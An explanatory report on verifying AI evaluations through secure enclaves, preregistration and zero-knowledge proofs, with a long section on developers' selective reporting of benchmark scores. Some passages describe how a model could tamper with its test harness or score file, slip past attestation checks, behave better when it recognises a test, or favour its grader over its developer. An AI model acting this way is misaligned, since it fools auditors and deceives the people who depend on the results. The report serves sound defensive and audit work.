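Schnabl and colleagues give the cost of their enclave as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the prices in their own table give a ratio of about 48 ($5.80 against $0.12). The 21.7 figure is for the four-core processor without an enclave, which cost $2.61. Adding the enclave multiplies that cost by another 2.2, mainly because it requires renting a larger machine. Most of the expense therefore came from using a CPU instead of a GPU. The team expected a version with a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to perhaps five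 times.

Even a 48-fold increase in cost may not matter much for a short test. Suppose a model gives 500 answers of 256 tokens each, the toxicity test's maximum. At the prototype's rates, this would cost about $7.40 and take 19 hours, compared with 15 cents and 11 minutes on the GPU. An auditor could accept that, but a hospital that wants summaries while the doctor waits could not, so the final stage of the protocol needs faster hardware much more urgently than the test does.

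The 4-bit model did about as badly on MMLU outside the enclave as inside it, so the enclave does not explain the lower score. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the 7.5-percentage-point gap between the enclave and the GPU to the coarser weights and a lower limit on how much text the model could take in. They attribute the smaller differences among the 4-bit runs to randomness in how the model chooses words. A signed record could contain either 48.6% or 52.6%, and a reader who saw only one score would not know how easily the other could have come out. An auditor who wants a dependable figure has to run the test several times and have the enclave sign the spread of scores.

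The gap also weakens the case for testing a rounded copy. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could deploy the full model and use the signed link between the hashes to convince others that the test of the rounded copy is a valid approximation. The link proves where the copy came from, but whether it behaves like the full model has to be measured for each kind of risk. Their own comparison found 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers out of 500 at 2, 4 and 8 bits. These counts are too small to rule out a moderate difference, so a cautious hospital would ask for the exact model that the auditor tested.

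Everyone involved in this prototype had to trust Amazon, which designed the enclave and owned the machine. The team proposes repeating the test on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can rely on whichever record they trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off as genuine but puts the secrets at greater risk, because just one broken enclave could leak the weights or the questions.

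### Google's model and AVERI's questions

Public models and public benchmarks can show that the software works, but not that a company would trust it with real secrets. An earlier trial had the same limitation. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, describes a small trial with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the 2024 trial used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of Anthropic's own. Five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for a secret test, and moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds.

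On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which both sides had secrets to protect. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, acknowledge that contracts and promises not to log prompts "have long kept external test prompts confidential", and present the enclave as an additional technical safeguard. Google supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the cloud machine. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran one test with questions from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context.

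AVERI's questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, AILuminate simulates a user with malicious or vulnerable intent but at most moderate knowledge. It would therefore provide little evidence about what an expert attacker could get from the model. MLCommons also warns that a good result means only that the test found no critical weaknesses, and that results vary considerably with the choice of prompts.

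The machine combined an Intel TDX processor with one confidential NVIDIA H100 GPU. OpenMined's PySyft software collected each side's code and data, and ran nothing until both sides had approved it. Trask and colleagues describe how the two sides get that far:

1. One party rents the enclave and starts it. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other privileges.
2. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
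3. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each party can upload a mock model or a mock test for the other to practise on.
4. Each party uploads its real code and data, blacking out any code that it wants to hide.
5. Each party reads what it can of the other's code and approves or rejects it.
6. After both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

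An auditor would worry about the developer's power to switch off the machine if the developer could see the test going badly. In the pilot, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, so it would have had little basis for deciding when to shut the machine down.

The technical paper reports no scores, and AVERI's own published account, by Carly Tryens, gives no safety score either. MINT Research, which read both documents, reports that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the responses, then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. MLCommons, by contrast, has published AILuminate grades for other companies' models, such as "Very Good" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and "Good" for GPT-4o. The pilot is therefore evidence that two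 organisations could agree to run such a test, but the public learned nothing from it about how safe Gemini is.

AVERI's staff also graded the answers outside the enclave. In the Cambridge design, the grading code runs inside, so the signed record covers the score. In the Google pilot, attestation could at most show how the answers were produced, and anyone relying on the grades would have to trust AVERI. That included Google, which could not check a grade unless AVERI chose to show it the question. Human grading still has advantages, because an automatic grader can mistake a refusal for a harmful answer or miss a subtly harmful one.

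### Approving code that the other side has blacked out

The approval step draws on an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. They can agree on a short public program that compares two numbers and then deletes them, check that an enclave is running it, and each enter their wealth. This works because both can read the whole program. But Google and an auditor may each bring code containing trade secrets, so neither can read everything that will run beside its own data.

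Trask and colleagues observe that even a secret program consists of small, ordinary operations. A basic step from an open-source library such as PyTorch, like adding two tables of numbers, reveals nothing secret by itself. A developer can therefore hide how the steps are arranged if it proves that every hidden step comes from an approved list. The list can include functions that do local arithmetic but excludes those that can open a network connection. OpenMined's syft-restrict tool checks the hidden code when a party submits it. The auditor then learns that the code has no permitted way to send out the test questions, without learning how the model works.

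This rule is better at keeping the test questions secret than at ensuring that the answers are genuine. Using only arithmetic, a program could run a different model, or make the model more cautious whenever a prompt looks like a test question. The approved list would allow both, because neither sends data out of the enclave. To rule them out, the auditor needs evidence that customers get the same hidden code and weights that were tested.

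The pilot did not fully follow the rule. Google found it too difficult to run Gemini using only parts from open-source libraries, so it kept some of its own implementations, and according to the paper, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knowingly accepted this. The code that serves the model has the best opportunity of any software in the enclave to copy the questions, because it must read them to answer. It exchanged data with the other programs through a local channel inside the machine, but that alone doesn't prevent a program from also opening a network connection.

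The evidence supports a weaker claim than Isaac and colleagues' statement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The questions did not pass through Google's ordinary API, so they should not have ended up in its usual logs, and an accidental leak into training data became much less likely. A deliberate leak would have required Google to hide something in code that outsiders had not fully inspected. AVERI also had to rely on Google for the other checks, because outsiders could not reproduce each build of the operating system and Google's own services verified the attestation. Google had little reason to risk a scandal over a few test questions, but a guarantee that rests on a company's reputation is similar to the contracts that the enclave was supposed to improve on.

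The label "double-blind" is open to dispute too. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the people who assess them know who received the drug, so hopes and loyalties can't bias the assessment. AVERI's graders knew they were grading Gemini. They could have come closer to the medical meaning by mixing its answers with those of other models and removing the names. Trask and colleagues use "double-blind" to mean that neither side can see the other's secret, which "mutually confidential" would describe more exactly.

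The claim to be first also rests on the use of a commercial language model and another organisation's closed benchmark, since MedPerf, a medical benchmarking platform from MLCommons, had already tested encrypted imaging models in a Google enclave. Calling Flash-Lite "frontier-class" is generous, because Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, and it had been generally available for over a year. It was a sensible choice for a first attempt because it fitted on one GPU, but Google risked less than it would have with its best model.

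### Whether the enclave would catch a model that tampers with its test

Trask and colleagues speculate about testing more advanced models on dangerous skills such as hacking. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its harness, weights or sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match the attestation and the machine would stop at once. This safeguard would be useful to auditors if it worked. MINT Research reports that OpenAI found rising rates of complex cheating during a training run that contributed to a model involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

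The suggestion conflicts with the same paper's example of an administrator who logs in to an enclave and edits the program after the chip has signed its report. A model that gained the ability to run commands as an administrator could also edit the program, and the chip would not automatically recompute the hash.

Whether an auditor could detect the model's change would depend on where the model made it. If it altered a program file that the enclave measures at startup, the next start would produce a different hash, and an auditor who checked it would refuse to send more questions. If it altered the harness in memory, the existing report would not change. A change to an unmeasured settings file, like those Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's system, might not show up even after a restart. A measurement of the software alone would also not cover the weights, which arrived during initialisation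 in the Gemini pilot.

A model can also cheat without changing any code. Suppose a hacking test lets the model write files, and the scoring program reads the final score from one of them. The model could write "100" in that file. All the software would still match its approved hash, because the flaw was already there when everyone approved it.

A hash mismatch doesn't stop a machine unless a program checks for it and can act on it. An auditor could build a program that runs where the model cannot reach it, hashes the harness again after every question, and releases the key to the next question only if the hash is unchanged. The Cambridge sandbox instead keeps the model away from the software that signs the result. Either approach would do more to contain a hostile model than the launch hash does, but either could have bugs that a good enough hacker would find.

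### Letting the auditor look inside the model

An auditor who sees only a model's answers has a further problem if the model can tell when it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this ability increasingly affects tests for deception, because a model may behave well during a test and differently in use. Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) had already called for outside evaluators to examine models' internal workings. The proposal *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* says such access might reveal, among other things, abilities that a model is suppressing and dangerous knowledge that its developer tried and failed to remove.

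One such method uses activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. An auditor might compare the activations for obvious test questions with those for ordinary requests, and find a pattern that appears when the model detects a test. The auditor can then subtract that pattern while the model answers a dangerous question. If the model gives instructions that it previously refused to give, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on detecting the test. Subtracting a pattern can also damage the model in other ways, so the result needs careful interpretation.

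Activations can give away the weights. In a simple linear layer, the output is the input multiplied by a table of weights, *y* = *Wx*. An auditor who collected the exact inputs and outputs for enough different prompts could line them up as tables *X* and *Y* and solve for the weights:

*W* = *YX*⁻¹

For a layer with 4,000 inputs, 4,000 independent examples would be enough. Real models have other kinds of layers and rounding errors, but a developer still has good reason not to let raw activations leave the enclave in bulk. The proposal addresses this with a standard interface that gives the auditor analytical signals without the raw parameters, and a controlled exit that limits how much anyone could extract. For example, the auditor could receive one number for how strongly the "this is a test" pattern appeared in each answer, while the activations stay in the enclave.

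Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, designed an architecture of this kind and tried out part of it on servers from Tinfoil, the private-inference company. The design lets an auditor record and alter activations, measure how sensitive an answer is to each part of the prompt, and see which of the model's specialised sub-networks were used. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. The test ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, using vllm-lens, an inspection tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. Anyone can download GLM-5.1, so the test put no company's secrets at risk, but the model was far larger than any that would fit on the single GPU in Google's pilot.

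Enclave protection added 33 to 38% to the running time, mostly because of how the inspection tool ran the model. The central processor has to send the GPU hundreds of instructions to produce one token. Ordinary serving software records the sequence once and then has the GPU replay it on a single command. The inspection tool uses small pieces of Python code to copy out activations after each layer. A replay would skip that code, so the tool turns recording off and the processor sends every instruction separately. In an enclave, encryption adds a small delay to each instruction sent to the GPU.

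| How the model ran | Without enclave protection | With enclave protection | Extra time | Extra time for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded instructions | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Separate instructions, no inspection tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| Separate instructions with inspection tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The middle row shows that the overhead was still 33.1% with the inspection tool removed and the recording off. Most of the overhead therefore came from turning off the recording, and copying the activations added only a few percentage points. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest recording the layers that the auditor is not inspecting and sending separate instructions only for the rest, though nobody had yet built this.

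The percentages understate the total slowdown an auditor faces. An inspected run in the enclave took 2.168 seconds, almost five times the 0.445 seconds of ordinary serving without protection. Most of that slowdown comes from the inspection tool and would occur on an unprotected machine too. The total time matters for planning an audit because the auditor has to rent eight expensive GPUs until the audit ends.

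These measurements also cast doubt on the loss of less than 5% that Trask and colleagues cited from NVIDIA. Even without inspection, the loss in the Tinfoil test was 6.7% for GLM-5.1. Phala, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate the losses caused by the protection it sells, measured 13 to 22% on NVIDIA's newer B300 chips for models that use all their weights on every token, and up to 25% for models that use only some of them. Phala found that the loss is growing because each generation of GPUs calculates faster while the encrypted path for data lags behind. An auditor can accept a 25% loss on a test that lasts a few days, but a host that serves millions of customers would find it much harder to ignore.

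### One workflow for many tests

Even looking inside the finished model may not be enough. MINT Research describes a proposal from Apollo for outside assessors to examine several versions saved during training, because signs of scheming might appear partway through and later become hidden. Apollo's own tests on a training run of OpenAI's o3 model found large changes between versions. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version put the preferences of whatever would grade it above those of its developer 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. An auditor following this proposal would have to repeat the enclave test for each version, possibly with different questions and additional parties.

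Until recently, each new arrangement needed its own protocol. *Cove*, a framework for audits inside enclaves, divides the work into components that different audits can share. Each component takes in data with known hashes, runs an approved computation, and produces a signed statement that the next component checks before it starts. The three stages of the Cambridge protocol fit this pattern, since the enclave that serves the hospital relies on a record signed by the enclave that ran the test. To test another saved version of the model, the developer would change only the weights, and a regulator could add a second test without redesigning the first.

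The framework is designed for confidential benchmarks, answers that come with proof of the model's tested abilities, and two parties verifying capabilities for each other, but only the benchmark has been demonstrated from start to finish, on Intel hardware with software from Phala. The greatest saving would probably be in labour, which Trask and colleagues found to be the main bottleneck. Lawyers and code reviewers could approve a shared component once and reuse that approval until the component changed. But they would need to review it more carefully than a program written for a single test, because a bug in it would affect every audit that used it.

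## What a genuine test record can still hide

A signed record from an enclave can show that a particular model scored 84% on a particular test, but not how many other results the developer discarded. A developer can mislead the hospital without forging anything. It can test many variants and publish the best, choose a harness that suits its model, test a version it doesn't sell, or stop testing when the score looks good.

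In *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning AI tests, Carro, Burnell and colleagues compare selective reporting of AI test results with drug development, where companies often buried evidence that a drug did not work or had side effects. They add that leading AI developers say very little in the reports they publish with new models about why they chose their benchmarks, or whether they ran others and left them out.

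### Meta's 27 variants

The best-known case involves 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, which LMArena runs. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 contests in early 2025, including the anonymous models' answers about their identity. They traced the 27 variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and found another 16 Meta variants on a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had ten variants on the main ranking, and academic laboratories had none. Providers did not have to publish the scores of variants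 they dropped.

To measure the advantage, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking.

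LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies favouring any provider. It says that LMArena's rules on testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024, and that any provider may enter as many variants as the system can handle. It also points out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. They do, but this supports the study's main concern, because if the 17-point gap is only noise, a provider can publish the higher score without having a better model.

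The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On a chess-style rating scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 52% of contests, and a 100-point lead about 64%. The simulation is therefore good evidence that selection raises scores, but poor evidence of how much it raised them on this ranking.

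LMArena says the gain disappears as new visitors vote. It promised that if more than ten models were tested in parallel before release, it would label scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. That is a reasonable correction for a ranking that keeps collecting votes, but it doesn't work for the signed record of a finished test, which gets no new votes. Singh and colleagues instead want to ban withdrawing scores and set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time.

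### How much luck the best score contains

Suppose a developer has 27 variants, each of which would answer 80% of questions correctly in the long run. The auditor gives each variant its own random set of 500 questions. Chance moves each score up or down by a typical amount called the standard error:

standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

The highest of 27 independent scores is on average about two standard errors above the true value. The developer can therefore expect to publish a score of about 83.6% for a model whose true score is 80%. A reader who calculates the usual 95% margin of error around the published score gets a range of roughly 80.4% to 86.8%, which excludes the true 80%.

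| Equal variants tested | Average overstatement, 500 questions | Average overstatement, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 2.1 points | 1.0 point |
| 27 | 3.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 4.5 points | 2.2 points |

The effect is larger if the hospital has set a pass mark. With a mark of 83%, any given variant would have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 27 would pass is about 3 in 4.

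Real variants are neither independent nor equal. If they all answer the same questions, a lucky set of questions raises all their scores, so picking the best score overstates ability by less. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the overstatement falls from 3.6 to about 2.5 points. If the variants differ in ability, the winner is probably better than average, which supports LMArena's argument that its ranking helps providers find their best models. But the winner was probably lucky too. When true differences between variants are about as large as the standard error, luck accounts for roughly half of the winner's lead over the average.

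The developer can remove this bias by choosing its favourite variant and then testing it once on 500 new questions. The second score is a fair estimate no matter how many variants the developer tried before, as long as it publishes the score whether it is high or low.

### Favourable software, unsold versions and early stopping

When a model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools, the harness can affect its test score more than the choice of model does. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming tasks. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% with the same standard harness. The score of one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 45.9% to 55.4% when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. That gain of 9.5 points is about twice the 4.9-point gap between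 the highest and lowest of the six scores. On another programming test, GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12% when only the harness changed.

A developer can fairly report a score from a good harness if the customer gets that harness too. A programmer who uses Claude Code would reasonably want the 55.4% figure, but one who plans to build a different tool around the model would not. The comparison becomes misleading when a developer tries several harnesses on its own model, publishes the best score, and sets it beside a rival's score from a standard harness. Zhang and colleagues therefore want testers either to use one fixed harness for every model or to vary the harness systematically and report how much the scores change.

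The second approach matters more on some tests than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared how different harnesses ranked the same models. Agreement between the rankings was 0.85 out of 1 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing test, though the second estimate is very uncertain.

The version of Meta's Llama 4 that was tested was also not the one released. According to The Decoder, Meta acknowledged, after criticism, that it had entered a chatbot optimised for Chatbot Arena. The ordinary version, Maverick, later did significantly worse there. Collecting new votes would not have fixed this, because Arena's visitors really did prefer the special version. Anyone could have detected the difference by comparing a signed hash of the tested weights with the released model, but not a change to the instructions or filters around the same weights.

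A developer can inflate a score by stopping the test early, even with one model and one harness. In the 500-question example, a model with a true score of 80% has about a 5% chance of scoring 83% or more. If the developer may look at the score after 100 questions, the chance of seeing 83% or more is about 27%. The developer can stop there and publish, or continue and look again later.

Rerunning a short test has a similar effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran the same model in the same harness twice on 15 customer-service tasks and got 73.3% the first time and 86.7% the second. Both scores were genuine, but a developer that wanted a flattering one could have rerun the test and reported the higher score.

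### Fixing the plan before the first run

Medicine's answer to selective reporting is preregistration: researchers file their methods and planned analysis before they see any results. An AI audit can combine this with the commitments and logs described earlier:

1. The developer and the auditor write a plan. It includes hashes of the model, the test and the harness, the settings, the number of runs, the scoring rule, the grounds for stopping or excluding a run, and the method for combining the runs into one headline score.
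2. They publish a commitment to the plan, *c* = H(*r*, plan), in a transparency log under the developer's name, with a date for revealing the plan.
3. Before each run, the enclave adds a start entry containing *c* and a run number. The auditor's software releases the key to the questions only after it sees that entry.
4. When the run ends, the enclave logs the score or the reason for the failure. If someone cuts the power, the start entry remains without a matching result.
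5. On the promised date, the parties reveal the plan and publish every run, including failures and aborted runs. They calculate the headline score by the agreed rule and explain any departure from the plan.

Logging the start of each run is essential because an enclave loses its memory when it shuts down and cannot count earlier runs. The Cambridge design logs only finished tests, so a run that the host switches off halfway leaves no trace. Suppose a plan allows three runs, and the log contains five starts, three scores and one crash report. A reader can see that there were two more starts than the plan allowed and that one of the five runs has neither a score nor a crash report.

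The parties also have to decide in advance how to treat a crashed run. If the developer can see the score during a run, it can stop one that is going badly and blame the hardware. The enclave should therefore hide scores until the run ends. The plan could also require the auditor to repeat any crashed run and to count more than one or two crashes as a failed test.

Logging under the developer's name matters because each of 27 variants has a different hash. A hospital that searches the log for the hash of the model it bought would find one excellent record and miss the other 26. The hospital needs to see every test the developer logged while developing the product, or at least how many there were.

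A developer could hide selection by committing to 27 secret plans, one for each variant, and later revealing only the plan for the winner. Auditors can counter this by counting the commitments and treating any that the developer hasn't revealed by the deadline as a failed test.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration matters more when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, contrary to the common objection that it suits only slow, expensive experiments. Cost used to discourage researchers from trying variation after variation, and preregistration can now provide that restraint. The paper also argues that fixed plans don't prevent unexpected discoveries, because researchers can still explore freely if they label the results as exploration. A plan can also include many prompts and settings, with a rule fixed in advance for summarising them, such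 as reporting the worst result.

Some researchers already work this way. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system for writing personalised content, fixed its data, scoring rules and stopping criteria before the formal test, limited the number of changes to the system, and kept every failed attempt. But the practice is rare in public reporting. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. Its database has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, which was empty for every benchmark. Some plans may exist without a public link, but readers of the results couldn't use them.

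The same survey found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold about half the time. Some of these differences are due to chance or set-up, but readers usually have no second score to compare.

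Tools that make advance plans tamper-evident are also new. A Manifund funding appeal for one such tool says that adoption is close to zero. Its author has an interest in showing that the problem is unsolved, but the empty field in the survey supports the point.

### Runs outside the log

Even a complete log covers only the runs that pass through it. The developer owns the weights and can test them on its own machines as often as it likes. If the test is public, the developer can try 27 variants in private, choose the best one, file a plan for one run, and repeat that run inside the enclave. The log will show one start and one good score, as it would for an honest developer.

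A secret test makes this much harder because the questions are available only in logged runs. The developer can still practise on similar questions, and may tune the model to that style, but luck on those questions does not carry over to the real ones. The official score should therefore be a fair estimate of how the chosen model does on that test.

Timing can also rule out hidden runs. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses researchers who try different models and settings until an analysis gives the answer they want. On 25 March 2026, its team committed to the data, 11 configurations, exclusion rules and the types of model it would test. The team then tested six models released after that date, so no earlier runs on them were possible.

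That order doesn't work for a developer, which has the model before anyone else. An auditor can reverse it by writing the questions only after the developer has committed to the model's hash. The developer then cannot have trained that model on those questions or used them to choose it. This takes more work, since every audit needs new questions and the auditor must show that they are as difficult as the old ones.

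A developer can also approach five auditors, each with a separate log, and publicise only the most favourable report. Each log would be complete, but only a shared register that all the auditors had to use would reveal the other four audits.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Suppose everyone follows the plan, and the hospital gets a complete record of a model scoring 91% on a multiple-choice medical exam. The hospital wants to know whether the model leaves drug allergies out of discharge summaries, and the exam may reveal little about that. Researchers call this a problem of validity. A test is valid for a purpose if its results support the conclusion people want to draw.

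Well-known tests have failed this requirement. Carro and colleagues cite an analysis of four benchmarks for fairness in language software, which found severe weaknesses in how all four defined what they measured. They also cite tests of common-sense reasoning and of understanding other people's beliefs, on which models looked impressive until researchers added better controls. Even if the earlier scores had been signed and accurately recorded, they would still have supported the wrong conclusion.

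An average can also hide the failures that matter. Two models might each get 90% of summaries right, but one always fails on the same rare condition while the other fails unpredictably on all kinds of patients. The hospital could send the first model's difficult cases to a doctor, but it would have to check everything the second one wrote. Researchers at Princeton University, commenting on NIST's draft guidelines for benchmark tests, argue that accuracy is not enough and that testers should treat reliability as a separate objective.

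### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-designed test may mislead if the model recognises it. Apollo Research has called for deeper access to models because of this problem. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a total of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Newer models did better in each of the three commercial families they compared. The study did not measure whether models think about being tested without being asked, or whether they change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

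Auditors cannot rely on a model's answers to show that it has recognized a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations in all six open models they studied. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognized a test, and the strength of the signal hardly predicted which answers contained such a sign.

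The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes weakening the model's internal sense of being tested, which modestly increased its cooperation with harmful requests. This suggests that ordinary tests may make the model look somewhat safer than it is. Alternatively, Anthropic says, wondering about a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did, and a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

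Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. An enclave could have proved that every answer was genuine, but the evaluator still would not have known whether customers would get similar answers.

### What secrecy helps and what it harms

Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data and also prevents private rehearsals with the real test. In July 2026 NIST launched a voluntary programme based on this idea. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme withholds test data from models before testing so that the results are more rigorous than those of ordinary public benchmarks. It starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Defense One, 2026).

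Keeping the test questions secret doesn't prevent the use of a harness that inflates scores or the testing of a version that isn't for sale. If the parties may also keep the results secret, selective reporting becomes easier. Secret questions help only a little with models that can detect tests. A model can't recall questions it has never seen, but it may still detect a test because the questions are unusually tidy or unlike what real users would ask.

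Keeping a test secret harms its validity most, because outsiders cannot find a wrong answer key, an ambiguous question or an unfair grader in a test they cannot read. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), members of an international network of government testing bodies say evaluators should provide enough information for others to understand and trust their results. An auditor with a secret test can partly do this by publishing its scoring rules and a random sample of questions, which it then stops using.

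The auditor can also release the whole test later. Anyone can then check the file against the hash the auditor committed to before the first run, and look for mistakes in the questions. By then the hospital may have used the model for a year, so the auditor should let a few independent doctors read the questions in confidence before the test begins.

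## Zero-knowledge proofs of evaluation results

The signed test records described so far depend on a chip maker, whose key authenticates the enclave that produced them. A developer can remove this dependence by running the test on its own machines and publishing a zero-knowledge proof of the result. Anyone can use the proof to check that the computation was correct without learning its secret inputs, in this case the model's weights.

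South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave an early demonstration that covered many kinds of models. In their scheme the developer proves that it knows secret weights *W* for which three things are true:

*c* = Commit(*W*)

*yᵢ* = F(*W*, *xᵢ*) for every question *xᵢ*

score = the share of answers *yᵢ* that match the answer key

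Here *c* is the published commitment and F is the published procedure for running the model. The hospital could learn in this way that a model with the committed weights answered 455 of 500 stated questions correctly.

### Turning a model into equations

The developer first publishes *c* so that it can't change the weights later. It then rewrites the model as a long list of equations. Most of a language model's computation is multiplication and addition, which are easy to convert. For example, a step that computes *y* = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* becomes three equations: *u* = *w*₁*a*, *v* = *w*₂*b* and *y* = *u* + *v*. The developer runs the model and records every intermediate value, such as *u* and *v*. If the recorded values satisfy all the equations, the model ran correctly.

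The equations in a zero-knowledge proof need exact numbers, but language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. With 32-bit numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because rounding removes the 1, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. The order of additions can therefore change the result, and that order can vary with the software and the number of requests a GPU handles together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial models can answer the same question differently even when they always choose the most likely next token.

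*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) removes the ambiguity by replacing the model with an integer version in which the inputs determine every rounding step. To prove that 1,003 ÷ 16 rounds to 63, for example, the developer shows that 1,003 + 8 = 63 × 16 + 3, and that the remainder, 3, lies between 0 and 15. Without the limit on the remainder, the developer could claim that the answer was 50 and the remainder 211.

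The arithmetic also starts again from 0 when it reaches a large prime number, so a value that was wrong by exactly that prime would still satisfy the equations. Solberg's system, Sable, therefore limits every quantity to less than the prime it uses, which is about 2.1 billion.

Some functions in a network, such as exponentials, don't reduce to a few multiplications. The developer computes these with a public table of inputs and outputs, and proves that every input-output pair it used appears in the table. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens contains about 108 billion lookups, including those that enforce the limits on remainders.

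### Why checking can cost less than recomputing

If the hospital checked every equation itself, it would need the weights and would do as much work as the developer. Proof systems avoid this with random checks. A simple example is Freivalds' test for matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a language model's computing time.

Suppose someone claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third table, *C*. If each table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes 4,096³ multiplications, or about 69 billion. In Freivalds' test, the checker picks a random column of numbers *r* and compares two results:

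*A*(*Br*) and *Cr*

This requires multiplying a table by a column three times, which takes 3 × 4,096² multiplications, or about 50 million.

For example, if *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If a cheat submits a product *C* with 51 in place of 50, and the checker picks *r* = (1, 2), then *A*(*Br*) is (63, 143) but *Cr* is (63, 145), which exposes the error. A cheat who knew *r* beforehand could change the second row to (45, 49), which is also wrong but gives 143 and passes. The cheat must therefore commit to *C* before anyone picks *r*. If the checker then draws each number in *r* at random from about 2.1 billion values, and does the arithmetic modulo the number of values, a wrong product passes less than once in two billion attempts.

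Freivalds' test is fast but not zero-knowledge, because the checker holds all three tables, and in a language model one of them would contain the secret weights. Sable uses a related method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about whole tables to a claim about a few random combinations of their entries. The developer commits to its recorded values, receives random challenges, and shows that its replies agree with the commitments. In practice, the developer computes the challenges by hashing what it has already committed to, so it can't choose convenient ones and the hospital doesn't have to take part.

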